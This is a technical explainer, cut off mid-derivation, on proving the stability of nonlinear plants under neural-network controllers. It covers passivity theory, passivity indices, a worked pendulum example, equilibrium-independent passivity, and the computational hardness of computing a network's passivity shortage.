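# Passivity-based stability verification for neural-network controllers of nonlinear systems

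## What does it mean to verify that a neural-network feedback loop is stable?

Passivity-based stability verification is a way to prove that a physical system will settle down when a neural network controls it. Control engineers call the physical system, such as a drone, a robot arm or a power grid, the plant. In a feedback loop, sensors measure the plant, the network turns the measurement into a command, the command acts on the plant, and the sensors measure again. A badly tuned loop can make a plant oscillate violently even if the plant would have stayed at rest on its own.

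Engineers have been interested in using neural networks as controllers since at least the end of the 1980s. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification* (Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: a large enough network can approximate any continuous control law, and it can run on small hardware with little computation. The difficulty is showing that the resulting feedback loop is stable. One way to do this is to use passivity, a property based on energy accounting.

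### The loop and its equilibrium

In continuous time the plant obeys

ẋ = f(x, u),  y = h(x),

where x is the state (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity), u the input and y the measured output. A digital controller acts in steps, and the first equation then becomes x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). The plant is nonlinear if f is anything other than a weighted sum of states and inputs. A pendulum already qualifies, because the pull of gravity on it varies with the sine of its angle.

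A feedforward network computes its output π(y) one layer at a time:

w₀ = y
wᵢ = φ(Wᵢ wᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, m
π(y) = C wₘ + d

The matrices Wᵢ and C hold the weights, and the vectors bᵢ and d hold the biases. The activation function φ acts on each entry separately; common choices are tanh and the ReLU, max(0, v). The command to the plant is u = −π(y), where the minus sign expresses negative feedback. Many papers write u = π(y) instead, and flipping the signs of C and d converts one form to the other. Newton and Papachristodoulou call the combination of plant and network a neural feedback loop in *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022).

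An equilibrium of the loop is a state x* where, in continuous time, f(x*, −π(h(x*))) = 0. If every bias is zero and φ(0) = 0, as for tanh and the ReLU, the network outputs zero when its input is zero, so a plant that rests at the origin without input still rests there with the network attached. Nonzero biases can move the equilibrium. For example, the plant ẋ = −x + u with y = x and the trivial network π(y) = y + b form the loop ẋ = −2x − b, which rests at −b/2. If b ≠ 0, a stability proof about the origin would therefore concern a point that is not an equilibrium. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) accordingly proves its first theorems for zero biases and adds a separate theorem, about deviations from an arbitrary equilibrium, for networks with biases.

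### Kinds of stability

An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that all trajectories starting within δ of it stay within ε of it forever. A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable because a small push produces only a small swing, even though the swing never dies out. Asymptotic stability also requires nearby trajectories to converge to the equilibrium, as they do for a pendulum with friction. The definition includes both conditions because a trajectory that eventually converges could still make a long and damaging excursion first.

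Asymptotic stability is global if every starting state leads back to the equilibrium. Otherwise it is local, and the region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to the equilibrium. For example, a weak motor may be able to return a pendulum to upright from a lean of five degrees but not fifty. The exact region can rarely be computed, so verification methods produce an inner estimate, which is a set that lies inside it.

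Some guarantees concern disturbances instead of starting states. A system has finite gain if the size of its output signal, totalled over time, is at most a fixed number γ times the size of its input signal, plus a constant that depends on the starting state. In a car with sound suspension, for example, the movement of the cabin is at most a fixed multiple of the size of the bumps in the road. The small-gain theorem gives a simple stability test for feedback loops. If two systems have gains γ₁ and γ₂ with γ₁γ₂ < 1, the loop that joins them has finite gain too. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) formalises this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

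Incremental convergence, or contraction, compares two runs of the same system. In the definition that *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses, any two state sequences under the same input satisfy

|x¹(k) − x²(k)| ≤ β αᵏ |x¹(0) − x²(0)|, with 0 ≤ α < 1.

In a contracting system, trajectories from different starting points converge, just as two identical rooms on the same heating schedule, one initially cold and one warm, end up at the same temperature. Contraction can be checked without knowing the equilibrium, which helps when the network's biases have shifted it. If the system's equations do not change with time, strong contraction guarantees that exactly one equilibrium exists and that every trajectory approaches it exponentially fast (*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, 2026). This makes contraction a strict requirement. A loop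 with two equilibria, such as a pendulum that can balance upright as well as hang, cannot be contracting over its whole state space, even if it behaves well near one of them.

### Proof, simulation and inconclusive tests

The usual way to examine a trained controller is to simulate it from many random starting states. A single diverging run refutes global stability, but converging runs can't prove it, because there are infinitely many starting states and every simulation stops at some point. Even a grid of ten thousand starting states in a six-dimensional state space has fewer than five points per axis. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, make the same objection to Monte Carlo studies, and Calafiore and El Ghaoui reserve the word certificate for controllers that have passed a separate mathematical check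 after training. A certificate is an object, such as a function or a set of matrices, whose checked properties prove the claim.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Most stability tests for neural loops are sound but incomplete, so a loop that fails a test may still be stable. An incomplete test can also understate the region in which a loop is stable, as in Newton and Papachristodoulou's example of a Duffing oscillator, a spring-like system, controlled by a network with two layers of two neurons. When they replaced the plant's cubic term with a rough bound, they could verify stability only within a circle of radius 0.2. When they kept the cubic term and searched among richer functions, they proved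 the same loop stable from every starting state.

Exact verification is possible in some settings. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it computes a quick bound on the expression that must keep its sign, for instance the change in an energy-like function over one step. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region of states into smaller boxes and bounds each one again. It repeats this until the result is "verified" or "falsified", or until time runs out and the result is "unknown". Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, note that exact approaches of this kind can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

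Even a sound proof applies only to a mathematical model. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers bound the network's behaviour in exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its numbers. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, and in double precision as 1. They built networks in which such differences trigger hidden behaviour, and all the verifiers they tested missed it. These networks were image classifiers designed to be malicious, so the result does not show that ordinary controllers fail this way, but deployed controllers also round their numbers. The equations that model the plant are inexact too, and their error is often larger than the rounding error.

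### Why there is no fast exact test

A linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) is asymptotically stable exactly when all eigenvalues of A have magnitude below one. A computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

One nonlinearity is enough to change the picture. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (1997), in *Complexity of stability and controllability of elementary hybrid systems*, studied systems of the form

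x(k+1) = (A₀ + ν(cᵀx(k)) A₁) x(k),

where ν is a fixed scalar function that is not constant and stays between its limits at minus and plus infinity. A sigmoid neuron fits this description. They proved that deciding asymptotic stability for such systems is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a dynamical system. From a formula with m clauses they construct two matrices. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, a product of the two matrices in the matching order stretches a certain vector by the factor m; if none does, no product of that length stretches any vector by more than m − 1. A scaling factor placed between the two cases turns the first into a trajectory that never dies out and the second into decay from every start. Extra state variables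 store the assignment and pass it to ν, which selects the matrix at each step. A fast stability test would therefore solve 3SAT fast.

Detailleur and colleagues restate the result as hardness for a loop with a single-neuron network. That reading fits a plant in which the input multiplies the state, x(k+1) = A₀x(k) + u(k)A₁x(k), with one neuron computing u. The theorem does not directly cover a linear plant to which the neuron's output is added. Since the network always has one neuron, the difficulty comes from the dimension of the state, and a method that handles the network separately does not avoid it.

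NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time test that is right in every case, unless P = NP, but it does not make any particular loop intractable. In a survey of complexity results for control, Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000) stress that people routinely solve many NP-hard problems in practice. They also report a stronger negative result for recurrent networks x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k)), where σ clips each entry to the range from 0 to 1. No algorithm can decide in every case whether all trajectories of such a network converge to the origin. The natural response is to use sound but incomplete tests, which keep the computation manageable but are not guaranteed to give an answer.

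### Bounding the activation functions

Most of these tests replace each activation function by an inequality that it satisfies. For tanh and the ReLU, the slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1:

0 ≤ (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (a − b) ≤ 1.

A sector bound is weaker. It says that the graph of φ lies between two straight lines through the origin with slopes α and β, or

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0.

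ReLU and tanh both lie in the sector from 0 to 1. That sector also contains the zero function and the identity, so a proof that uses only the sector bound must also hold for neurons that are switched off or fully linear. Yin and colleagues tighten the sector by restricting the input v. If |v| ≤ 1, tanh lies in the sector from about 0.76 to 1. This tighter bound holds only while the trajectory stays in the region that keeps v small, so the proof must also show that it stays there. If a neuron has a bias, the lines bounding the sector must pass through its equilibrium point instead of the origin. The slope bound gives such a sector around any point. ReLU can also be described exactly, since w = max(0, v) is equivalent to w ≥ 0, w ≥ v and w(w − v) = 0. Detailleur and colleagues observe that tanh satisfies no polynomial equation, so polynomial constraints can only enclose it.

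A cruder summary of the network is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which |π(y) − π(y′)| ≤ L|y − y′| for all pairs of inputs. Activations with slopes between 0 and 1 never increase distances, so the product of the norms of the weight matrices is an upper bound on L. Ten matrices of norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, but the true constant may be far smaller because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction most. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a Lipschitz bound on the network in an incremental version of the small-gain test.

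To combine such bounds with the plant, many methods use a linear matrix inequality (LMI). For the linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k), one looks for a symmetric matrix P such that V(x) = xᵀPx is positive away from the origin and falls at every step, which means

P ≻ 0 and AᵀPA − P ≺ 0.

The signs mean that the matrix's quadratic form is positive, or negative, for every nonzero vector. The unknown entries of P appear only linearly, so the solutions form a convex set that semidefinite programming, a standard kind of convex optimisation, can search efficiently.

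Yin and colleagues extend this to a linear plant with a neural controller. They give each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and require

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) + Σᵢ λᵢ (Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) < 0,

where Δvᵢ and Δwᵢ are the deviations of the neuron's input and output from their equilibrium values. The sector bound makes every term of the sum non-negative, so V must fall. The inequality has to hold for all combinations of state and neuron outputs, and the matrix that expresses it has one row for each state and each neuron. With two states and two layers of 32 neurons, that is a 66-by-66 matrix with 67 unknowns, 64 of them multipliers. With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the matrix has 10,002 rows. Slope bounds between pairs of neurons carry more information but multiply faster still, as Newton and Papachristodoulou warn: 64 neurons form 2,016 pairs, and 10,000 neurons about 50 million.

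### Three families of method

Passivity methods check the plant and the network separately to see whether either ever releases more energy than it has stored or received. The loop is stable if the two results satisfy a short condition, whose size need not depend on the number of neurons.

Lyapunov methods search for a single function of the loop's state that decreases along every trajectory, as V does above. The function's level sets give an inner estimate of the region of attraction. The plant and the network usually appear in the same inequality, so the search tends to require more computation as either grows.

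Reachability methods start from a set of initial states and compute, for each time step, a set guaranteed to contain every state the loop can reach at that step. The guarantee covers only the steps computed and does not by itself show that the loop converges.

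## What is passivity, and why does it let the plant and the network be checked separately?

A passive system never releases more energy than it has stored or received. The concept comes from electrical circuits, where voltage times current is the power entering a component. Resistors and capacitors are passive, but a voltage source is not. In mechanics, the corresponding product is force times velocity, or torque times angular velocity. For plants without an obvious physical energy, another function of the state can take the place of energy.

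### Storage functions and supply rates

Jan Willems put the idea into general form in 1972. A storage function S(x) ≥ 0 plays the part of stored energy, and a supply rate w(u, y) plays the part of incoming power. A system is dissipative with respect to w if every trajectory satisfies

S(x(t)) ≤ S(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵗ w(u(τ), y(τ)) dτ.

For a differentiable S this is the same as Ṡ ≤ w(u, y). The choice w = γ²|u|² − |y|² makes it a statement that the gain is at most γ. The choice w = uᵀy, the inner product of input and output, makes it passivity:

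Ṡ ≤ uᵀy.

Because S is never negative, no one can extract more energy than S(x(0)) from a passive system (Borja and Ortega, 2026, *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*). The inner product requires u and y to have the same number of entries, so a network in such a loop must output as many commands as it receives measurements.

Take a hanging pendulum with friction, driven by a motor at the pivot. In units that make its inertia and the largest gravity torque equal to 1, it obeys

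θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −sin θ − bω + u,  y = ω,

where θ is the angle from straight down, ω the angular velocity, u the motor torque and b = 0.6 the damping. Its energy is S = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ, which is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest. Differentiating gives

Ṡ = ω(−sin θ − bω + u) + ω sin θ = uy − by².

The gravity terms cancel, and what remains is the motor's power minus the friction loss. The pendulum is therefore passive.

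For plants of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, y = h(x), David Hill and Peter Moylan turned the definition into an algebraic test in the 1970s. Such a plant is passive with a differentiable storage function S exactly when ∇Sᵀf ≤ 0 and h = gᵀ∇S. The first condition means that the plant doesn't generate energy without input. The second means that the sensor has to match the actuator. For the pendulum, gᵀ∇S is ω, so a motor torque pairs with a measurement of angular velocity. If the sensor measured the angle instead, the pendulum would not be passive, because S would have to equal θω plus some function of θ, which is negative for some speeds.

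### The passivity theorem

Connect two passive systems in negative feedback, so that

u₁ = e₁ − y₂,  u₂ = e₂ + y₁,

where e₁ and e₂ are outside signals such as disturbances and measurement noise. Adding the two storage functions gives

Ṡ₁ + Ṡ₂ ≤ u₁ᵀy₁ + u₂ᵀy₂ = (e₁ − y₂)ᵀy₁ + (e₂ + y₁)ᵀy₂ = e₁ᵀy₁ + e₂ᵀy₂.

The terms y₂ᵀy₁ and y₁ᵀy₂ cancel because of the minus sign in the feedback, which means that each system receives whatever power the other delivers. The loop is therefore passive, with storage function S₁ + S₂, and this sum never increases without outside signals. George Zames proved stability theorems of this kind in 1966 using only input and output signals.

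The proof uses only each system's own passivity inequality, so it doesn't require writing down the equations of the combined loop or searching for a function of the joint state. Either system can be replaced by another passive one without checking the remaining system again. In the matrix inequality of Yin and colleagues, by contrast, every neuron adds a row to a matrix that also contains the plant.

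Moalemi and Forbes (2024), in *Input-Output Stability of Gradient Descent*, work through a case in which a static nonlinear map, the counterpart of the network, is in feedback with a simple dynamic system. Gradient descent minimises a function f by the steps

x(k+1) = x(k) − α∇f(x(k)).

The map is the gradient ∇f, and the dynamic part is an accumulator that adds up the steps. A discrete-time system whose output doesn't respond instantly to its input can never be passive, so Moalemi and Forbes add a direct path of strength D from the accumulator's input to its output. They compensate for it inside the gradient block, which leaves the loop unchanged. The accumulator is then passive exactly when D ≥ α/2, a condition that depends only on the algorithm's step size α. For the functions they study, whose gradients lie in a sector with upper slope L, the gradient block stays strictly passive if D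 < 1/L, which depends only on the function. A D that meets both conditions exists whenever α < 2/L, the familiar limit on the step size.

### When is a static network passive?

A feedforward network has no memory, so it can't store energy, and S₂ = 0 will do as its storage function. The dissipation inequality then reduces to

yᵀπ(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

The condition that yᵀπ(y) ≥ 0 for all y is also necessary for passivity. If yᵀπ(y) = −c < 0 for some y, then holding the input at that y for a time T extracts energy cT, which exceeds any finite initial stored energy when T is large enough.

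With one input and one output, the condition means that the graph of π stays in the first and third quadrants. With several inputs and outputs, it means that the angle between y and π(y) never exceeds 90 degrees. A map that turns every vector by exactly 90 degrees is still passive, since it neither absorbs nor supplies power. Individual tanh and ReLU neurons are passive, but a network of them may not be, because negative weights can reverse the sign of the output, as in π(y) = −tanh(y).

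When a passive network controls a passive plant, it acts as a brake. Its command u = −π(y) never adds energy to the plant, because uᵀy = −yᵀπ(y) ≤ 0.

### Excess and shortage of passivity

Friction gives the pendulum more passivity than the theorem needs. A system is output strictly passive if

Ṡ ≤ uᵀy − ρ|y|² with ρ > 0,

and input strictly passive if

Ṡ ≤ uᵀy − ν|u|² with ν > 0.

*Recent Advances in Analysis and Design of Cyber-physical Systems using Passivity Indices* (Zakeri and Antsaklis, 2019) defines the output index as the largest ρ, and the input index as the largest ν, for which the corresponding inequality holds. A positive index indicates an excess of passivity, and a negative index indicates a shortage.

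The output index is the largest positive feedback gain that can be applied around the system before it stops being passive. With the energy S above, the pendulum has an output excess of 0.6, so a motor that adds a torque of 0.6ω to its other commands cancels the friction exactly. If a mechanical plant has any excess of passivity, it is usually at the output. An excess at the input is possible only if part of the output responds instantly to the input, and a velocity does not respond instantly to a torque.

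For a static network the input index is the smallest value of yᵀπ(y)/|y|² over all nonzero y, or the greatest lower bound if no smallest value exists. The shortage κ is the amount by which it lies below zero:

yᵀπ(y) ≥ −κ|y|², with κ ≥ 0 as small as possible.

For π(y) = −0.5 tanh(y) the shortage is 0.5, since tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1.

Suppose now that each of two systems satisfies

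Ṡᵢ ≤ uᵢᵀyᵢ − νᵢ|uᵢ|² − ρᵢ|yᵢ|²

for some pair of numbers, of either sign. In the loop without outside signals, u₁ = −y₂ and u₂ = y₁, so the sum is

Ṡ₁ + Ṡ₂ ≤ −(ρ₁ + ν₂)|y₁|² − (ρ₂ + ν₁)|y₂|².

If ρ₁ + ν₂ > 0 and ρ₂ + ν₁ > 0, the loop has finite gain from outside signals to outputs. Each sum pairs one system's output index with the other's input index because each system's output feeds the other's input. Zakeri and Antsaklis quote a matrix version with the same two sums on its diagonal. Borja and Ortega print the condition as ρ₁ + ν₁ > 0 and ρ₂ + ν₂ > 0, which must be a slip. Constant gains of −½ and 2 satisfy that version, with (ν₁, ρ₁) = (−1, 2) and (ν₂, ρ₂) = (1, ¼). In the loop, however, they give u₁ = e₁ + u₁, which has no solution unless e₁ = 0.

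For a plant with output excess ρ and no input excess, in feedback with a network of shortage κ, the first condition reads κ < ρ. The second asks for a positive output index of the network, and a small part of the margin ρ − κ can pay for it. If |π(y)| ≤ L|y|, then for any η > 0

yᵀπ(y) ≥ −κ|y|² ≥ −(κ + ηL²)|y|² + η|π(y)|²,

and a small enough η satisfies both conditions at once. What remains is the comparison of two numbers,

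κ < ρ,

whether the network has ten neurons or ten million. The size of the network matters only for computing κ, which is a separate problem.

The margin also determines how strongly the loop can amplify disturbances. With a disturbance e added to the command,

Ṡ ≤ (e − π(y))ᵀy − ρ|y|² ≤ eᵀy − (ρ − κ)|y|².

The gain from e to y is at most 1/(ρ − κ), which follows from bounding eᵀy by |e|²/(2(ρ − κ)) + (ρ − κ)|y|²/2 and integrating over time. For the pendulum, this bound is 1.67 with a passive network and 10 with a network whose shortage of passivity is 0.5.

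A single passivity index describes a system only coarsely. For linear time-invariant systems, *A Feedback Stability Theorem for Frequency-dependent Compensation* (2026) uses an index at each frequency instead, so one system can make up for the other's shortage of passivity at low frequencies and rely on the other at high frequencies. Each system can then be checked using only its own model, even if neither is passive. The theorem does not cover nonlinear networks, because they mix frequencies.

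### From falling energy to convergence

A falling storage function does not by itself bring the state to the equilibrium. Two further conditions are needed. S must have a strict minimum at the equilibrium, so that low energy means being close to it. The plant must also be detectable: if the output stays at zero, the state has to converge to the equilibrium. Borja and Ortega state this as

y(t) ≡ 0 ⟹ x(t) → x*.

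S falls at a rate of at least (ρ − κ)|y|² and can't go below zero, so it must level off, and y must be zero on any motion the trajectory settles into. By detectability, the only such motion is the equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore locally asymptotically stable, or globally if S also grows without bound in every direction.

A system's measured output can go to zero while part of its state keeps moving. Suppose an undamped pendulum is mounted beside the plant, with no sensor and no mechanical link to it. The combined energy never rises and the measured output goes to zero, but the added pendulum swings forever. Gradient descent gives a subtler example. At the limiting step size α = 2/L, Moalemi and Forbes can still prove a weaker form of input-output stability. But for f(x) = ½Lx², the iteration is x(k+1) = −x(k), which jumps back and forth and never converges. The output in their theorem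 is x plus the direct-path term, and these cancel at every step, so the output is always zero.

Commuri and Lewis (1997), in *A New Methodology for the Design of Adaptive Controllers Using "State-Strict Passivity"*, avoided the detectability condition by strengthening passivity. They subtract a multiple of |x|² from the supply rate instead of a multiple of |y|², which makes every part of the state lose energy. They needed this for adaptive controllers, whose weights change while the network runs. These weights are states with their own storage function, the squared distance from their ideal values, and the sum of the two storage functions again proves the result. The update rule adjusts the weights according to the tracking error and also pulls them towards zero, so they can't grow without limit. If disturbances are bounded, the theorem proves that the tracking error and the weights stay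 bounded, but not that the error vanishes. They tested the method in simulation on a plant with two inputs, with networks that included one with five hidden neurons. A network with fixed weights is simpler because it has no state.

### The pendulum with a network attached

Let the network measure the angular velocity and command the torque u = −π(y). The energy then changes at the rate

Ṡ = −yπ(y) − by² ≤ (κ − b)y².

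With b = 0.6, any network whose shortage is below 0.6 makes the energy fall whenever the pendulum moves. If the pendulum stays still, ω = 0 and ω̇ = 0, so sin θ = −π(0). A continuous network with finite shortage must output zero at y = 0. Otherwise, just to one side of zero, yπ(y) would be negative and roughly proportional to |y|, which no fixed multiple of y² could offset. So sin θ = 0, and the pendulum can rest only straight down or exactly upright.

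The upright position has energy 2. A pendulum that starts with less energy can never reach it, so it must end up hanging down. The set of states with S < 2 is therefore an inner estimate of the region of attraction. A pendulum that starts in this set also keeps ½ω² < 2, so the network only receives speeds between −2 and 2, and it is enough to check the shortage on that interval.

The network π(y) = −0.5 tanh(y) pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already moving. This adds energy, but friction removes more, so S falls at a rate of at least 0.1y². If the factor is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the net damping of slow swings is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and small swings grow.

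The same accounting shows why this loop can't hold the pendulum upright. If the pendulum starts at rest a tiny distance from the top, its energy is just below 2 and can only decrease, so it never returns to the top. A stronger brake only slows the fall. Near the top, a deviation grows like exp(λt), where λ is the positive root of λ² + (b + k)λ − 1 = 0 and k is the slope of the network at zero. This root is positive for every k, though it shrinks from about 0.74 at k = 0 to about 0.09 at k = 10.

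The obstacle is the storage function, because its potential energy is greatest at the top, where a stability proof needs a minimum. Borja and Ortega describe the usual remedy, which is energy shaping followed by damping injection. If the controller can also measure the angle, it can apply u = 2 sin θ + v, which reverses the effective pull of gravity. The function ½ω² + 1 + cos θ then satisfies the same inequality with v as the input and has its minimum at the top. A network with shortage below 0.6 can now supply v = −π(ω). This requires an exact model of gravity and a motor that can produce twice gravity's largest torque.

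### Biases and moving equilibria

A network's shortage can be finite only if π(0) = 0, which often fails when the network has biases. For π(y) = tanh(y) + 0.3, the product yπ(y) is already about −29y² at y = −0.01, and the ratio yπ(y)/y² becomes more negative as y approaches zero from below. Yet the loop behaves well. At rest, the network applies a torque of −0.3, and the pendulum hangs about 17.5 degrees to one side. The energy measured from straight down is the wrong storage function for that position. A change of set-point, such as a new target speed for a motor, moves the equilibrium in a similar way.

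Hines, Packard and Arcak (2011), in *Equilibrium-independent passivity*, introduced a definition for this situation. For every equilibrium of the plant, with constant input ū, state x̄ and output ȳ, there must be a storage function that is zero at x̄ and satisfies

Ṡ ≤ (u − ū)ᵀ(y − ȳ).

For the pendulum held at an angle θ̄ by the torque ū = sin θ̄, a suitable function is

S = ½ω² + cos θ̄ − cos θ − (θ − θ̄) sin θ̄,

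whose derivative is (u − ū)ω − bω². Near θ̄ it is positive as long as θ̄ is less than 90 degrees from straight down, so here the property is local. The network now enters through differences of its outputs:

Ṡ = −(π(y) − π(0))y − by² ≤ (κ − b)y²,

where κ is the incremental shortage, the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that

(y − y′)ᵀ(π(y) − π(y′)) ≥ −κ|y − y′|² for all y and y′.

The constant 0.3 cancels, the incremental shortage of tanh(y) + 0.3 is zero, and the tilted position is asymptotically stable. *Equilibrium-Independent Dissipativity with Quadratic Supply Rates* (2017) studies the same requirement for general quadratic supply rates and gives an algebraic test like Hill and Moylan's, with an incremental stability condition instead of the usual one.

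If the incremental shortage is zero, the network is a monotone map, meaning the inner product of an input difference with the resulting output difference is never negative. *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018) notes that monotonicity, incremental passivity and equilibrium-independent passivity are the same property for a static map. Monotonicity is stricter than ordinary passivity. A scalar function that rises, dips and rises again while staying positive for positive inputs can be passive, but it isn't monotone.

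For a plant with states the two notions differ. Incremental passivity compares any two trajectories and requires a storage function of both states with

Ṡ ≤ (u¹ − u²)ᵀ(y¹ − y²).

Incremental passivity implies equilibrium-independent passivity, because one of the two trajectories it compares can be constant, as *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games* (2025) shows. For linear time-invariant systems, both properties coincide with ordinary passivity. Incremental passivity also has a loop theorem. *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* (2025) states that a negative feedback loop is stable if one part is incrementally passive and the other is strictly incrementally passive.

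In practice, the engineer doesn't have to know where the equilibrium is. Its location depends on both the plant and the network, so having to find it would undo the separation. According to *Duality and Network Theory in Passivity-based Cooperative Control* (2013), it is enough to verify that an equilibrium exists. If the bias in the example were 1.2 instead of 0.3, the torque would exceed the largest pull of gravity and the pendulum would never come to rest, so this check is still needed. *A Geometric Method for Passivation and Cooperative Control of Equilibrium-Independent Passivity-Short Systems* (2019) similarly defines input and output indices as the largest values that hold at every equilibrium, so an excess of passivity in one part can again make up for a shortage in the other.

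### When is passivity necessary?

The passivity theorem gives only a sufficient condition, and converse theorems determine what one loses by relying on it. In the simplest of these, Khong and van der Schaft (2017, *Converse passivity theorems*) show that a well-posed loop is passive with respect to the outside signals e₁ and e₂ if and only if both parts are passive. Their proof uses the cancellation in the passivity theorem in reverse. The energy supplied to the loop is the sum of the energies supplied to the parts, and setting u₂ = 0 or u₁ = 0 isolates one term of that sum.

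A stronger converse concerns stability in feedback with an unknown system. The usual motivation is a robot touching objects, most of which are passive but which can't all be modeled in advance. In *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017), Khong and van der Schaft prove that if a system has a uniformly bounded gain in feedback with every bounded passive system, it must be output strictly passive. They had first stated this for all bounded time-invariant systems, but the later proof covers only systems that are the sum of a linear time-invariant part and a passive linear one. They illustrate the result with a mass m, whose damping d may be negative, attached to an ideal spring of stiffness k. The mass obeys mv̇ = −dv − kq and q̇ = v, where v is its velocity and q is the extension of the spring. Its oscillations die out only if d > 0, which is also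 the condition for the mass to be output strictly passive.

*Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Khong and Kao, 2019) extends the converse to passivity indices when both systems are linear and time-invariant. A system that must remain stable with every partner up to a given shortage of passivity needs a matching excess. The pendulum near its hanging position is an example. The linear network π(y) = −κy has shortage κ, and when κ reaches 0.6, the network cancels the friction and the swings no longer die out. No method could therefore certify the pendulum for all networks with a shortage larger than 0.6.

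The test κ < 0.6 is designed for a whole class of networks, so it can be too strict for a particular trained network. Suppose the network pushes with a shortage of 0.8 only in a narrow band of speeds, say between 1 and 1.1, and brakes firmly at all others. It fails the test, although the pendulum loses far more energy than it gains over a full swing. A failed passivity test is therefore not evidence that a particular loop is unstable. The advantage of the test is that it covers every network below the limit, so after retraining, an engineer has to recompute κ but can keep the analysis of the plant.

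## How can one test whether a trained network is passive?

Checking the condition κ < ρ requires a value for the network's incremental shortage. For a network with one input and one output, this is the steepest downward slope of its graph, taken as a positive number, or zero if the graph never falls. For a network with several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian J(y), the matrix of partial derivatives of π at y, replaces the slope.

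### The exact criterion

Take two inputs y and y′ and let h = y − y′. Integrating the derivative along the straight line between them gives

hᵀ(π(y) − π(y′)) = ∫₀¹ hᵀJ(y′ + sh)h ds.

Only the symmetric part Jˢ = (J + Jᵀ)/2 affects the result, because the rest of J sends every vector to a perpendicular one. Since hᵀJˢh is at least |h|² times the lowest eigenvalue λ_min(Jˢ), the incremental shortage is

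κ = max(0, −inf λ_min(Jˢ(y))),

where the infimum runs over all inputs y. Belkouchi, Pesquet and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Truly Monotone Operators with Applications to Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, prove the criterion for monotone maps, and the same argument works for maps with a shortage. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but it is linear between them, so it is enough to check the Jacobian of each linear piece.

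The signs of the individual partial derivatives do not determine whether a network is passive. The linear map with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) has no negative entry, yet its symmetric part has eigenvalues 3 and −1, so its shortage is 1. Machine-learning papers often call a network monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) certifies this property after training, but for networks with several inputs and outputs, the property differs from the monotonicity that passivity needs.

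### Why the exact value is hard to compute

The eigenvalue is easy to compute at a single input, but finding the worst input is difficult. A hidden layer of 64 ReLU neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 2,081 regions, each with its own Jacobian, and a computer can check them all. With ten inputs, the same layer can create about 184 billion regions.

Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A small construction extends this to the shortage. Given such a network g, add inputs s, as many as g has outputs, and define

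π(x, s) = (0, g(x)).

The lowest eigenvalue of Jˢ is then minus half the spectral norm of the Jacobian of g. The incremental shortage of π is therefore half the Lipschitz constant of g, so a fast exact method for computing shortages would also compute Lipschitz constants quickly.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the Lipschitz problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. This is evidence that the growth seen in the count of regions, where each additional input raises the exponent on the network's size, is hard to avoid. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives a new proof of the known result that deciding coordinate-wise monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete.

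One way to simplify the problem is to ignore which neuron slopes can occur together. Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024), in *Contractivity of neural ODEs*, do this for differential equations whose right-hand side is a network layer, u̇ = σ(Au + b). They look for the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes that vary independently between m and 1. Apart from the sign, this is the same calculation as for the shortage. They prove that in the worst case each slope is generally either m or 1, which still leaves 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons. Their algorithm follows the gradient of the eigenvalue. It is a good way to find a bad combination of slopes, but it can stop at a local optimum, so it does not prove that no worse combination exists.

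### A linear matrix inequality for one hidden layer

An LMI gives up exactness in return for a guaranteed upper bound on κ. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

π(y) = W₂φ(W₁y + b),

whose activations have slopes between 0 and 1. For two inputs, let Δy, Δv = W₁Δy, Δw and Δπ = W₂Δw be the differences in the network's input, the neurons' inputs, the neurons' outputs and the network's output. The slope bound says that each neuron satisfies

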